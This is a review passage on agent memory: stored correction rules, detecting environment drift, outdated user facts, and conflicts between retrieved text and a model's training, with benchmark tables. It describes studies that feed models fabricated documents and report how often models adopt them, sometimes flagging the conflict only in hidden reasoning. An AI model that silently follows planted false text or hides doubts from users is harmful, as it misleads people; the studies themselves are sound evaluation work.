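The rule format also allows a rule to contain the answer to a specific task. The agent has to copy important values exactly, including dates, and replaces only customer details such as names. In the credit card task, a valid rule could be "WHEN a customer wants to close a card because of the annual fee, THEN waive the fee until 14 November 2026." This rule is correct whenever the task recurs because the simulated date doesn't change. At a real bank, the date would soon be wrong, and any store of information has this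 problem when conditions change. The rule also omits why the customer qualified for the waiver. Under the bank's policy, someone who has held the card for less than two years should instead be switched permanently to a card without a fee.

A better test of general learning is whether rules from some tasks help with others, and the experiment happens to include such a test. The agent finished each round before starting the next, so by the last tasks of round 1 its store already held rules from most of the other tasks. If those rules were general, first-round scores should have been clearly above the baseline. Tablan and colleagues report that they were not, for either model. They suggest that the benchmark's tasks are largely independent, each depending on its own decisive rule. That may be right, but the experiment still gives no evidence that learning carries over from one kind of request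 to another.

They also suggest that occasional mistakes are evidence against the agent reusing stored answers, since only a fairly general rule could mislead it on a different task. Of the 13 tasks Mistral had solved without memory, it still solved 10 with corrections and 11 with verdicts. But they attribute losses of this size to chance, in which case the losses aren't evidence that the agent misapplied rules.

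Other studies have found the same weakness. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) reports that memory transferred much more reliably between models than between datasets. Mitra and Saluja tested when-then lessons on customer service for a shop, using a frozen model with 9 billion weights. A larger model, which had been told the rules the agent was supposed to follow, wrote the lessons after reading the agent's mistakes. On isolated decisions, such as whether to change an address or ask first, the lessons raised accuracy from 70.3% to 80.9%. When the larger model had the same rules and followed the same process but didn't see the mistakes, accuracy was 76.8%, so about 60% of the gain didn't depend on the agent's experience. In complete conversations the gain disappeared, with 82.9% success without the lessons and 81.6% with them. The difference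 was also close to zero on 40 tasks that weren't used to develop the lessons.

Even so, a service agent that handles a request correctly after one correction is useful, because many customers ask for the same things. An experiment could measure how well the agent's rules generalize by changing the facts so that the right action changes too, for example by giving the credit card customer one year with the bank instead of three. Another could compare the rules with a store of the corrected action lists, kept word for word. If the store did as well, turning corrections into rules would have added little.

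### Perfect feedback and no trained rival

The program that grades the benchmark is always right about whether the agent passed, and its corrections are always valid. In real use, a customer may be satisfied with the wrong account, and a hurried colleague may correct a case wrongly. Such errors could be hard to remove, because the agent's instructions forbid it to contradict or weaken a rule marked as verified. Spark can lower the ranking of bad rules or remove them, but the experiment did not test these features against false feedback.

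Each condition ran only once, so the intervals above account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between repeated runs of the experiment. In published runs on the shop benchmark, between 33% and 55% of tasks had different outcomes across four identical trials, according to an analysis cited by Mitra and Saluja. The bank study's main gains are unlikely to be noise, because they are averages over 388 conversations and appeared on two models. Smaller differences, such as Mistral's dip from 18 passes in round 2 to 16 in round 3, may well be noise.

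Four rounds are also too few to tell whether the improvement would last. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) followed systems for longer. Each of seven published memory systems fell from its peak in at least one setting. In a test where four strong models managed their own memories, all four improved at first and then declined, and one, DeepSeek V4 Pro, ended below its score without memory.

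The study didn't test a fine-tuned model either, so it doesn't show that stored corrections work better than training on them. Mistral Large has open weights, so it could have been trained on the same corrections. Judging by the earlier comparisons with few examples, retrieval would probably have done better than fine-tuning, since there was only one correct action list per task. But Ferraz and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained to use its store might have beaten both.

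### When the policy is already in the prompt

By the fourth round, Mistral had received three corrections for each of the 65 tasks it never solved. Sonnet had 35 such tasks. The search may have missed the right rule, or one sentence may have been too little for a task that can take up to 33 tool calls. Or the agent may have had the right text in its context and still acted wrongly, as models did with users' stated preferences.

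Shi, Zytek and colleagues measured this last kind of failure on the bank's policy documents by putting every document a task required into the prompt, so the agent didn't have to search. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 39.7% of trials, compared with 24.7% when it had to search. GPT-5.2 rose from 25.5% to 32.7%. On the four-out-of-four measure, Opus scored 26.8% with the documents supplied. Perfect retrieval would have fixed some failures, but most remained.

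Faults in the benchmark probably explain little of this. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked that each could be completed with the supplied documents, and worked through at least one correct solution by hand. Only four of 194 sampled conversations contained an error by the simulated customer that could have prevented success.

Many of the failures came from combining rules that were simple on their own. In one task, a customer asks to dispute a transaction and to raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the limit request has to come first, but many agents followed the customer's order. In another, a customer falsely says that the bank has approved all their disputes, and many agents paid out the money without checking. Other agents offered a savings account with an advertised bonus, even though a different account paid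 more without one.

Putting more text in the prompt does not solve this. When Shi, Zytek and colleagues included all 698 documents, the best score was about 12%, less than half the best score with search. A developer who steers an agent through its context therefore has to supply the relevant rules, leave out most of the others, and still rely on the model to work out how the rules interact.

Newer models are better at the whole task. An update to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports 37.4% for GPT-5.5, which had to find the documents itself. It made about half as many searches as GPT-5.2 but targeted them better, and it searched again when a customer changed the request. Current results in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* are higher, with Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3% and Grok 4.6 at 50.7%, though even the best model fails nearly half of the tasks. The figure of about 40% was therefore a limit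 of the models available in early 2026, since later ones have passed it without being given the documents.

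## When the environment changes after the memory was written

Drift occurs when the tasks stay the same but the environment or the user's wishes change after the agent stores an item. At a real bank, for example, the card-fee rule with its fixed date would go out of date. The retriever would still rank it as high as before, because it compares stored items with the query by similarity, and a change of policy alters neither the item nor the query. The frozen model may then follow the outdated rule as readily as a correct one.

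*GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) treats a stored experience as a record of a situation, an action and its outcome, and distinguishes two ways it can become false. One is visible drift, where the same action now has a different result. In one test, an agent shops on a simulated website. After it clicks "Buy Now", the site shows an advertisement page with several buttons, only one of which completes the purchase. The test then changes which button works, so the click in the agent's records no longer completes the purchase.

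With hidden drift, the result looks the same but its value has changed. For example, a shopper asks for something in a "warm colour", which at first means yellow and later means red. The agent can still find and buy a yellow item as before, and only the score shows the mistake. Changed preferences often have the same effect, as when a steakhouse booking still goes through after the user has become a vegetarian.

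To detect hidden drift, an agent needs feedback, such as a score, a complaint or a returned purchase. Yin and Du point out that if neither the results nor the feedback changes, no method that learns from experience can detect the drift.

### Checking records against new outcomes

GLOVE is a component that developers can add to an existing memory system. It works in four steps.

1. After each action, the software looks up earlier records of the same action in the same situation.
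2. It calculates what share of those records had the outcome that has just occurred. If the share is below a threshold, the new outcome counts as a surprise.
3. After a set number of surprises in a row for that situation and action, the agent repeats the action several times from the same situation.
4. The software deletes the old records for that situation and action, and stores the new outcomes in their place.

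For example, suppose the threshold is 4% and the store holds 20 records of clicking a button, where 19 clicks led to a confirmation and one led to an error message. Error messages make up 5% of the recorded outcomes, so another one is not a surprise, but an advertisement page is, because it appears in none of the records.

The agent waits for repeated surprises because a small set of records is a poor guide to what is normal. Yin and Du show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of n records with a given outcome differs from its true probability by at most

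√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For 20 records and 95% confidence, this is 0.30. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 738 records of the same action in the same situation, far more than most agents will have.

### How many retests are enough

A second bound covers the retests. If an action has K possible outcomes, the agent can estimate their probabilities to within a total error of ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, by repeating the action α times, where

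α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

The total error is the sum of the errors for all the outcomes. With two outcomes, a total error of 0.2 means that each probability is off by at most 0.1. For that error and 95% confidence, the bound is 2(2 ln 2 + ln 20)/0.04, or 219.1, so the agent needs 220 trials. Halving the error to 0.1 raises the number of trials to 877.

The bound gives a number of trials that is always enough, but the agent usually needs fewer. For two outcomes, the formula for stored records guarantees the same accuracy with 185 trials, and the usual approximation for opinion polls gives about 100. Detecting that a record is wrong can take far fewer. If a button used to work 95% of the time and nothing has changed, the probability of three failures in a row is 1 in 8,000, so three failed retests would be convincing evidence of a change. The agent needs the larger samples only to measure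 how often the button works now.

One retest is enough in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. GLOVE therefore starts with a few retests and adds more if the results remain inconsistent.

### Success before and after a change

The first table compares several memory designs for GPT-4o on the shopping site. Plain retrieval supplies past results from the same situation. MemoryBank lets older records fade, Voyager refines its records using feedback, and Generative Agents writes general reflections on its records. The button columns give the percentage of 20 attempts that succeeded, and the colour columns give a score out of 100.

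| Memory design | Button: before | Button: after, no check | Button: after, GLOVE | Colour: before | Colour: after, no check | Colour: after, GLOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 15 | 5 | – | 82.5 | 87.5 | – |
| Plain retrieval | 85 | 0 | 85 | 100 | 75 | 93.8 |
| MemoryBank | 85 | 20 | 90 | 100 | 81.2 | 98.8 |
| Voyager | 85 | 0 | 90 | 98.8 | 75 | 98.8 |
| Generative Agents | 80 | 0 | 95 | 98.8 | 75 | 75 |

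After the button changed, three of the four memory designs never succeeded without GLOVE. With GLOVE, all four did at least as well as before. After the colour changed, the agent without memory scored higher than every agent with unchecked memory, so outdated records were worse than none. GLOVE fixed three of the four designs but made no difference to Generative Agents.

Giving the agent more context did not solve the problem. When its context at every step included a complete successful attempt from before the change, instead of separate past results, it succeeded 95% of the time before the button changed and never afterwards.

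The second table compares models on FrozenLake, a game in which the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. All the models use plain retrieval. The visible change moves the holes, and the figures for it come from the second of two new maps. The hidden change swaps the values of two goals, one worth a full point and the other half a point.

| Model | Holes: before | Holes: after, no check | Holes: after, GLOVE | Goals: before | Goals: after, no check | Goals: after, GLOVE |
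|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 | 0 | 80 | 47.5 | 50 | 97.5 |
| Grok-3 | 100 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 90 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95 | 0 | 75 | 52.5 | 50 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85 | 0 | 75 | 42.5 | 95 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 95 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 0 | 75 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 0 | 75 | 42.5 | 100 | 100 |

With the new holes, every model's success rate fell to zero, and GLOVE recovered most of the loss. In each of ten repeated runs, Qwen3-30B's success rate was 0% without GLOVE's check and 75% with it.

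The results for the goals are harder to interpret. Several scores rose after the change even without any check, probably because those agents had been heading for the poorer goal, which then became the better one. Qwen3-30B had clearly found the better goal before the change, and GLOVE did not help it afterwards. A corrected record can show that the old goal is now worth only half a point, but the agent still has to discover that the other is worth more.

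On a third task, driving a car out of a valley, most agents either kept succeeding after the change or had never succeeded, so GLOVE had little to repair.

### Outdated warnings

Keeping only the newest result for each action is simpler than retesting. Yin and Du tried this with Qwen3-30B on FrozenLake. After the first map change, the model solved 16 of 20 tasks with this rule, the same number as with GLOVE. After the second change, it solved none with the rule and 15 with GLOVE.

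On the first new map, moving down from a certain square led into a hole, and the agent recorded this. On the second map the move was safe again, but the agent never chose it in 381 actions, so it never got the result that would have corrected the record. An outdated warning can therefore last indefinitely, whereas the agent tends to correct an outdated recommendation after following it and failing. The bank agent's rules about what to avoid, which it wrote after failures, would have the same problem as the warning.

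Yin and Du write that GLOVE solves this problem by also testing suspect records about actions the agent now avoids. But their published algorithm retests only the action the agent has just taken.

### The cost of checking

In the shopping test with MemoryBank, GLOVE raised the total number of actions only from 116 to 118 while the site stayed the same. After the first button change, it roughly doubled the total, from 128 to 254, including 86 retests. After the second, it roughly tripled the total, from 136 to 419, including 151 retests.

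Yin and Du tested whether GLOVE did better simply because it took more actions. They gave it and six simpler rules 310 actions each after the changes on FrozenLake. GLOVE used 30 of its actions for retests and completed 31 tasks. The best of the other rules, which cleared the whole memory every 30 steps, completed 18.

The amount of retesting also depends on how the software decides that two situations are the same. When it ignored product details such as colour and size, it treated ordinary differences between pages as changes in the site. The agent then made 39 retest steps per task and earned an average reward of 0.41. When the software included some of those details, the agent made 1.5 retest steps per task and earned an average reward of 0.68.

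### Actions that nobody can safely repeat

An agent that handles refunds can't pay out the same refund 220 times to find out how often the bank rejects it. When actions are costly or irreversible, GLOVE instead hides the contradicted record from the retriever and waits until the agent meets the same situation again during normal work. On FrozenLake, the agent recovered from the two changes at episodes 32 and 54 with this method, compared with 26 and 45 when it could repeat actions at once. The agent has no record to guide it until it gathers enough evidence, which could take months if the situation is rare.

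The fallback also starts only after something has gone wrong. *Actions Should Earn Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, EARN, that checks a memory before using it. A frozen model attempts a task many times, and EARN saves the most effective sequence of actions, called a route, along with the situation before each action. In the last few attempts, EARN replays the route without consulting the model, as long as the current situation matches the recorded one and the next action is available. At the first mismatch, it stops replaying for the rest of that attempt. The model then proposes actions again, and EARN raises the probability of those that led to higher scores in the past.

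ScienceWorld, the simulated science curriculum, tests this fallback because objects, materials and layouts differ between attempts, so a saved route may not apply. Sun and colleagues compared EARN with five other methods on five tasks, using a frozen Gemma 4 model with 31 billion weights. EARN had the highest average score over the last four attempts, or tied for it, in 14 of 15 comparisons, though many of these were ties. On testing whether a material conducts electricity, EARN scored 87.3 after 10 attempts and the next best method scored 47.5, but EARN's score fell to 75.0 after 30 attempts. The published results don't include how often the software replayed a route in ScienceWorld, so we can't use them to separate the value of the check from that of the adjusted probabilities.

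Checking in advance catches changes that are visible before the agent acts. It would miss the swapped goals in FrozenLake, because every square on the way to the old goal would still match the record. Sun and colleagues leave changing conditions and random outcomes to future work.

### Changes that a user never announces

Both methods compare situations or outcomes, which works less well for facts about a person. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which new information makes an old memory false without directly contradicting it. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, then months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that later plans the user's commute should not suggest the bike.

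Their benchmark contains 400 such cases within histories of up to 150,000 tokens, with three types of question for each case. The first is whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes that it does, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third requests help that depends on the new fact without mentioning either fact, such as a commute plan for the week. The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Chao and colleagues report that models often accept the outdated assumption in a question, and that systems can retrieve the new information but fail to act on it.

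The bicycle example also shows that deleting an outdated memory is risky, because the user may cycle to work again once the leg heals.

### Old and new versions in the same context

Keeping both the old and new versions of a fact can mislead the model. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured this effect by giving frozen models four numbered statements and telling them that a higher number meant a newer fact, which replaced any older one. In one condition, the context held the current fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, the outdated version took the place of one unrelated statement.

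Both models answered all 74 questions correctly in the first condition. With the old version present, Qwen2.5-7B got 44.6% right and Qwen3-14B got 87.8%. All 50 errors repeated the outdated fact. The effect is probably smaller for ordinary changes, because many of the "new" facts were false in the real world. For example, the test listed Thomas Kyd as the current author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, which contradicts what the models had learned in training.

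Raising the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 100 questions from 45% to 32%, even though the current fact was in the context every time.

### What different memory systems keep

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark called AgingBench to track ten memory systems over 50 simulated sessions. For six of them, the next table gives the percentage of facts lost from memory by the end and the percentage of changed facts for which the agent gave an old version. The same model maintained the memory and answered the questions.

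| Memory system | Facts lost: GPT-4o mini | Facts lost: GPT-6 Luna | Old version given: GPT-4o mini | Old version given: GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval of past conversations | 0 | 0 | 57 | 54 |
| MemoryOS | 0 | 0 | 87 | 85 |
| Mem0 | 10 | 8 | 87 | 35 |
| SimpleMem | 8 | 0 | 43 | 9 |
| Notes the model manages itself | 76 | 9 | 50 | 6 |
| Consolidating summary | 88 | 97 | 19 | 4 |

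Plain retrieval and MemoryOS kept everything but often gave outdated answers, even with the newer model. The consolidating summary, which the model repeatedly rewrites, tracked changes well but lost nearly everything that had stayed the same.

A stronger model helped only where it also wrote the memory. In plain retrieval, the model only reads what the retriever returns, and when a fact has many versions, the current one often isn't among the results. Zhu, Ro and colleagues conclude that no system is best at everything, which is true of their full results, but the trade-off shrinks with newer models. SimpleMem and the self-managed notes, both run by GPT-6 Luna, lost at most 9% of the facts and gave an old version at most 9% of the time.

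Questions about the history itself, such as what a value had been before or how often it had changed, were harder. Agents failed many of these even with every past conversation in the context. Zhu, Ro and colleagues suggest working out the answers when the information arrives and storing them.

A memory can also be damaged when a new model takes over maintaining it. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a consolidating summary from the older Haiku 4.5 after 30 sessions, the share of stored facts still in memory at the end was 64 percentage points lower than without the replacement. Retrieval-based systems hardly changed. This limits the advantage of leaving the weights alone, because a developer who switches to a newer model can lose part of a memory that the old model maintained well.

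### EvoArena: tasks that come in versions

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoArena* for keeping old versions of a memory, but with a history that explains them. For example, an updated permission rule may replace one that still applies to an older software release or to another organisation. Their benchmark, also called EvoArena, turns tasks in three areas into chains of versions.

- **Workflows.** There are 89 command-line tasks, almost all in five versions. In one, the agent always has to publish a web page on a server, but the versions change the deployment method, the folder, the permissions and the rules about branches.
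- **Code.** There are 50 chains of real updates from 12 software projects. After each step, the benchmark installs the correct solution, so one mistake does not spoil the next task.
- **Preferences.** There are 505 multiple-choice questions about ten invented users, whose preferences change over conversations of about 175,000 tokens. One user might love hard hikes, give them up after an injury, and later enjoy easy trails.

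EvoMem is a memory method that adds a history of changes to an ordinary memory. Whenever the agent revises an existing item, EvoMem saves the old text, the new text, the reason for the change and the evidence for it. For each query, the retriever searches both the current memory and this history.

The table shows percentages averaged over eight models. A workflow or preference chain counts only if the agent gets every item in it right. For code, the chain score is the share of steps solved before the first failure.

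| Area | Single tasks: without EvoMem | Single tasks: with EvoMem | Chains: without EvoMem | Chains: with EvoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflows | 43.6 | 46.0 | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| Code | 27.9 | 28.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Preferences | 47.3 | 49.0 | 40.0 | 43.2 |

Any chain is harder to complete than a single task, so the lower chain scores need not mean that agents struggle with change, which is how Xu and colleagues read them. If an agent had an independent 43.6% chance of completing each version of a workflow, it would complete a chain of five only 1.6% of the time, so the actual score of 21.5% suggests that agents perform fairly consistently across versions. The two scores for preferences are close because those chains hold only 1.6 questions on average. Comparing scores on the original version of each task with scores on later versions would isolate the effect of change.

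EvoMem's gains are small, and the largest are the hardest to attribute. The agent in the workflow tests has no lasting memory of its own, so EvoMem gave it both a memory and a history of that memory's changes, and either could explain the gains. The preference tests are a better comparison because their agent already had a memory. EvoMem raised scores there by 1.7 points on single questions and 3.2 on chains, but it lowered both scores for one model, GLM-5.1.

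Detailed results from the preference tests suggest that a history helps with questions about how a preference developed over time. Accuracy on these questions rose by 5.2 points, from 46.6% to 51.7% after rounding, but it fell slightly, from 29.5% to 28.6%, on questions about which of two conflicting preferences should take priority. In the code tests, EvoMem also reduced the share of cases in which an agent broke something that had worked before, from 9.1% to 6.3% on average across three models.

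These results are compatible with those of Poikarayil and colleagues, who recommend marking replaced facts as inactive instead of erasing them. A developer could keep old versions out of ordinary searches and retrieve them only when a question is about the past or an older release.

### What a fine-tuned model would need

The only trained system compared with GLOVE was Dyna-Q, a classic reinforcement learning method that contains no language model, so the results provide little evidence about how a fine-tuned language model would perform. Dyna-Q adapted well to a small change in the FrozenLake map, with its success rate rising from 74% to 90%. On larger maps with a bigger change, it succeeded only 20% of the time before the change and 27% after, while GLOVE stayed at 80%.

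The earlier experiment by Lv and colleagues is closer to this case. When they changed the adult ticket price, the supervised version lost accuracy and the version trained with reinforcement learning did not. The supervised version may have partly memorised the old calculation, whereas a model that has learned to look up the current price has much less to unlearn.

After deleting an outdated item from a store, the developer must also replace any remaining summaries and rules that the agent derived from it, because they may continue to steer the model. A fine-tuned model needs retraining, as it does after any bad example, but when the environment has changed, the developer must first collect new examples from it.

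The developer has to test the agent after either deleting a stored item or retraining. After a deletion, it is usually enough to recheck the requests for which the retriever used to pick that item. Retraining can affect unrelated behaviour, so it requires a wider set of tests. A store also makes it easier to detect that the environment has changed, because it already holds the old outcomes that GLOVE compares with new ones. A developer could make the same comparison for a fine-tuned agent, but only by keeping its training trajectories and recording what happens in use.

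## When retrieved text conflicts with the model's training

Retrieved text can contradict what a model learned in training even if the environment has not changed. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, whether the training is out of date or the text is wrong. For steering to work, the model must follow the text over its training at least some of the time, or no stored correction could change its answers. But a model that always followed the text would repeat every error in the store.

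The models tested by Poikarayil and colleagues accepted even false statements presented as current facts, but the prompt specified which statements to trust. Many systems put a document before the question without specifying whether the model should trust it.

### Altered documents in ClashEval

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered first without a document, to show what it had learned in training, and then with a document in which the researchers had changed the answer. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

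The first two columns of figures cover cases where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, and the last column covers the reverse. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Document wrong: model adopted it | Document wrong: model kept its own answer | Document right: model adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 |
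| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 |

In the remaining cases, the model gave a third answer. Only the two GPT models overrode their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, although Wu and colleagues' summary attributes this to models in general. Claude Opus adopted false documents about half as often as GPT-4o did, but the two used correct documents equally often. A model can therefore resist false text without using correct text less.

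### Implausible changes and confident answers

The models were less likely to adopt an answer the further it was from the truth. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for treating agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg on its own, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It answered 45 mg when the document contained that figure, but 20 mg when the document's figure was 300 mg. When asked where a man was born, it adopted Sevastopol in place of Simferopol, but not "Simpsonsopolis". This gives some protection against absurd errors but much less against believable ones, which users are also less likely to notice.

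Models were also less likely to adopt the document's answer when they were more confident in their own. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the model's unaided answer. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the chance of adopting the document's answer fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Even a 4.5-point drop is fairly small, so a confident model could still change a correct answer to match a false document.

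ClashEval also tests a method that generates one answer with the retrieved document and one without, then outputs the one with the higher average token probability, used as a measure of confidence. The method worked best when it compared percentiles instead of raw probabilities, because the probabilities were distributed very differently with and without a document. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from adopting a false document fell by about two-thirds, but errors from ignoring a correct one quadrupled. Since ClashEval's dataset contains far more false documents than an ordinary document store would, the method could lower accuracy in normal use.

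Adding four related documents to the context made models rely less on the altered one. GPT-4o's rate of adopting false answers fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, while its use of correct documents fell only from 90.3% to 86.8%. Claude Opus's rate of adopting false answers fell less, from 28.7% to 23.7%, and its use of correct documents fell more, from 90.1% to 77.8%.

### Events before and after the end of training

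Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, repeated this kind of test on newer models. They used 3,629 questions about news events, some from before the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates at which their training data ended) and some from after. For each question, a language model wrote one passage supporting the right answer and another supporting a plausible false one.

The table gives percentages for two instructions. The first, "own judgment", let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and told it to give the answer it believed correct if the two disagreed. The second, "verify", told it to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or decline to answer.

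| Model | Earlier events, false passage adopted: own judgment | Same: verify | Earlier events, right with true passage: own judgment | Same: verify | Later events, false passage adopted: own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 77.4 | 55.9 | 93.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 65.0 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 84.2 | 65.8 | 94.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.3 | 62.5 | 92.0 |
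| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 64.2 | 80.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | – | – | 71.6 |

These rates include questions that a model could not have answered unaided, so they aren't directly comparable with ClashEval's. GPT-5.1 could answer 78% of the earlier questions unaided and DeepSeek-V3 only 41%, which explains part of the gap between them. But o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini could answer about the same share, 62% and 60%, and GPT-4.1 mini still adopted false passages more than twice as often as o4-mini under the first instruction. The rate therefore depends a good deal on how much a model relies on the passage rather than its training, as well as on how many questions it can answer unaided.

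The models had learned almost nothing about the later events that could contradict the passage. Their accuracy without the passage was between 1.3% and 10.0%, and they adopted 72% to 94% of the false answers. Retrieval is useful because a model can accept a true passage about something new, but a model that does so will usually accept a false one as well.

### When "check the passage" makes things worse

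Instructing the models to verify the passage made all five adopt more false answers about earlier events. For example, one question asked whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020. The model o4-mini answered correctly when it had no passage, and also when it had a false passage and could use its own judgment. When told to verify the same passage, it gave the false name it contained, Julian Castro.

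The same instruction also made models reject true passages. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer. When using its own judgment, GPT-5.1 had answered 958 questions correctly whichever passage it was given. On 186 of these, it now declined to answer with the true passage and gave the planted answer with the false one.

The "verify" instruction tells the model both to check the passage and to answer from it rather than from memory. Lai and Huang tested these two instructions separately on 902 questions about later events. Telling models to prioritize the passage without checking it made them adopt more false answers, and adding the check reduced this for all five models tested. Across all the later events, only o4-mini adopted more false answers under "verify" than when using its own judgment, so the check seems to have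 offset the priority rule for most models. Lai and Huang did not separate the two instructions on earlier events, but the priority rule is the more likely cause of the increase there.

Another instruction warned the model about misleading passages and told it to prioritize its own knowledge. On earlier events, this recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that "verify" had displaced, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. Wu and colleagues had found a similar effect in GPT-4, which adopted the document's answer less often when told to use reasonable judgment than when told to adhere strictly to the document.

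A developer can therefore influence whether the model follows the retrieved text or its training by adding a standing instruction of a sentence or two. The right instruction depends on what the store contains. An agent reading its employer's refund policy should give the text priority, because its training can't have covered that policy reliably. An agent reading search results about well-known facts should probably not give them priority.

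### Convincing passages and silent changes of answer

Results vary so much partly because researchers write the false text in different ways. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two older experiments. In one, researchers replaced a name in an existing document, and models kept their trained answer 47% of the time. In the other, models read fluent passages written to support the false answer, and followed them 96% of the time. The same paper cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped from 89.2% to 33.7% when the conflicting text was highly plausible.

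Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested which answer a model gives and whether it tells the user about a conflict. They took 86 multiple-choice questions in health, psychology and economics that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B could all answer reliably, then had a language model write documents supporting a wrong option. The five tested models adopted the wrong answer in most cases, GPT-5.4 and Claude least often. Only about a third of the responses mentioned any conflict.

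Models that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer, though Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed out the problem and then followed the document anyway. Gemini and the two open models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. Many chat products hide the reasoning, so when the conflict is noted only there, the user would see a confident answer with no warning.

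Luo and colleagues then used the documents in more realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Language models had rated the plausibility, so experts might have rated the documents differently. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the false claim more often than the others, while Claude was more likely to refuse when the stakes were high.

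A conflict seems to matter much less when the model only has to restate the text. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models turned structured data into sentences, and some of the data contradicted real facts. Kimi K3, the main judge, rated the sentences from false data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the gap was three to four times as large, but still at most 0.2 points.

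### Context-aware decoding

When a text store is more reliable than the model's training, a developer may want the model to follow the retrieved text more often. Adjusting a single attention head, a small component that moves information between tokens, is not a dependable way to do this. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reviews research on these heads. An earlier study had found some that promoted the text's answer and others that promoted the memorised one, but later work found that heads could swap these roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

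Context-aware decoding works on the model's output instead. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, describe the problem with a question about how many football World Cups Argentina has won. The document listed victories in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answered "Two", in part because its training data ended before the third. Their method runs the frozen model twice for each token, once with the document and once without it. Each run gives every possible next token a logit, a raw score that software normally converts into a probability. The method combines the two logits:

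score = (1 + α) × (logit with document) − α × (logit without document)

The second term subtracts what the model would have answered from training alone, and α sets the strength of the correction. When α is 0, this is ordinary decoding. Suppose α is 1 and the model is choosing between an old answer from training and a new one in the document.

| Answer | Logit with document | Logit without document | Score with α = 1 |
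|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Old | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2 × 2.5 − 3.0 = 2.0 |

In ordinary decoding, the old answer scores higher, at 2.5 versus 2.0, even though the new answer is much more likely with the document than without it. After the correction, the new answer scores higher, at 3.5 versus 2.0. If these were the only two possible tokens, the probability of the new answer would rise from 0.38 to 0.82. Any α above 0.25 reverses the order in this example.

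OPAD, the method for strengthening a written principle, uses nearly the same formula, with the principle in place of the document and 1/β in place of α.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, a set of questions paired with documents in which a random name has replaced the right answer. A model scores a point for giving the replacement. The table shows the percentage of questions that got the expected answer, with α set to 1. It also includes the same kind of question with unaltered documents.

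| Model | Altered documents: ordinary | Altered documents: context-aware | Unaltered documents: ordinary | Unaltered documents: context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 14.7 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 35.5 |
| GPT-Neo-20B | 16.1 | 36.8 | 22.8 | 32.1 |
| LLaMA-30B | 9.6 | 37.7 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5-11B | 73.0 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

LLaMA's score on altered documents nearly quadrupled. FLAN-T5, the only instruction-tuned model of the four, already followed the documents most of the time and gained little. It did slightly worse on unaltered documents, which Shi and colleagues attribute to its training on that dataset.

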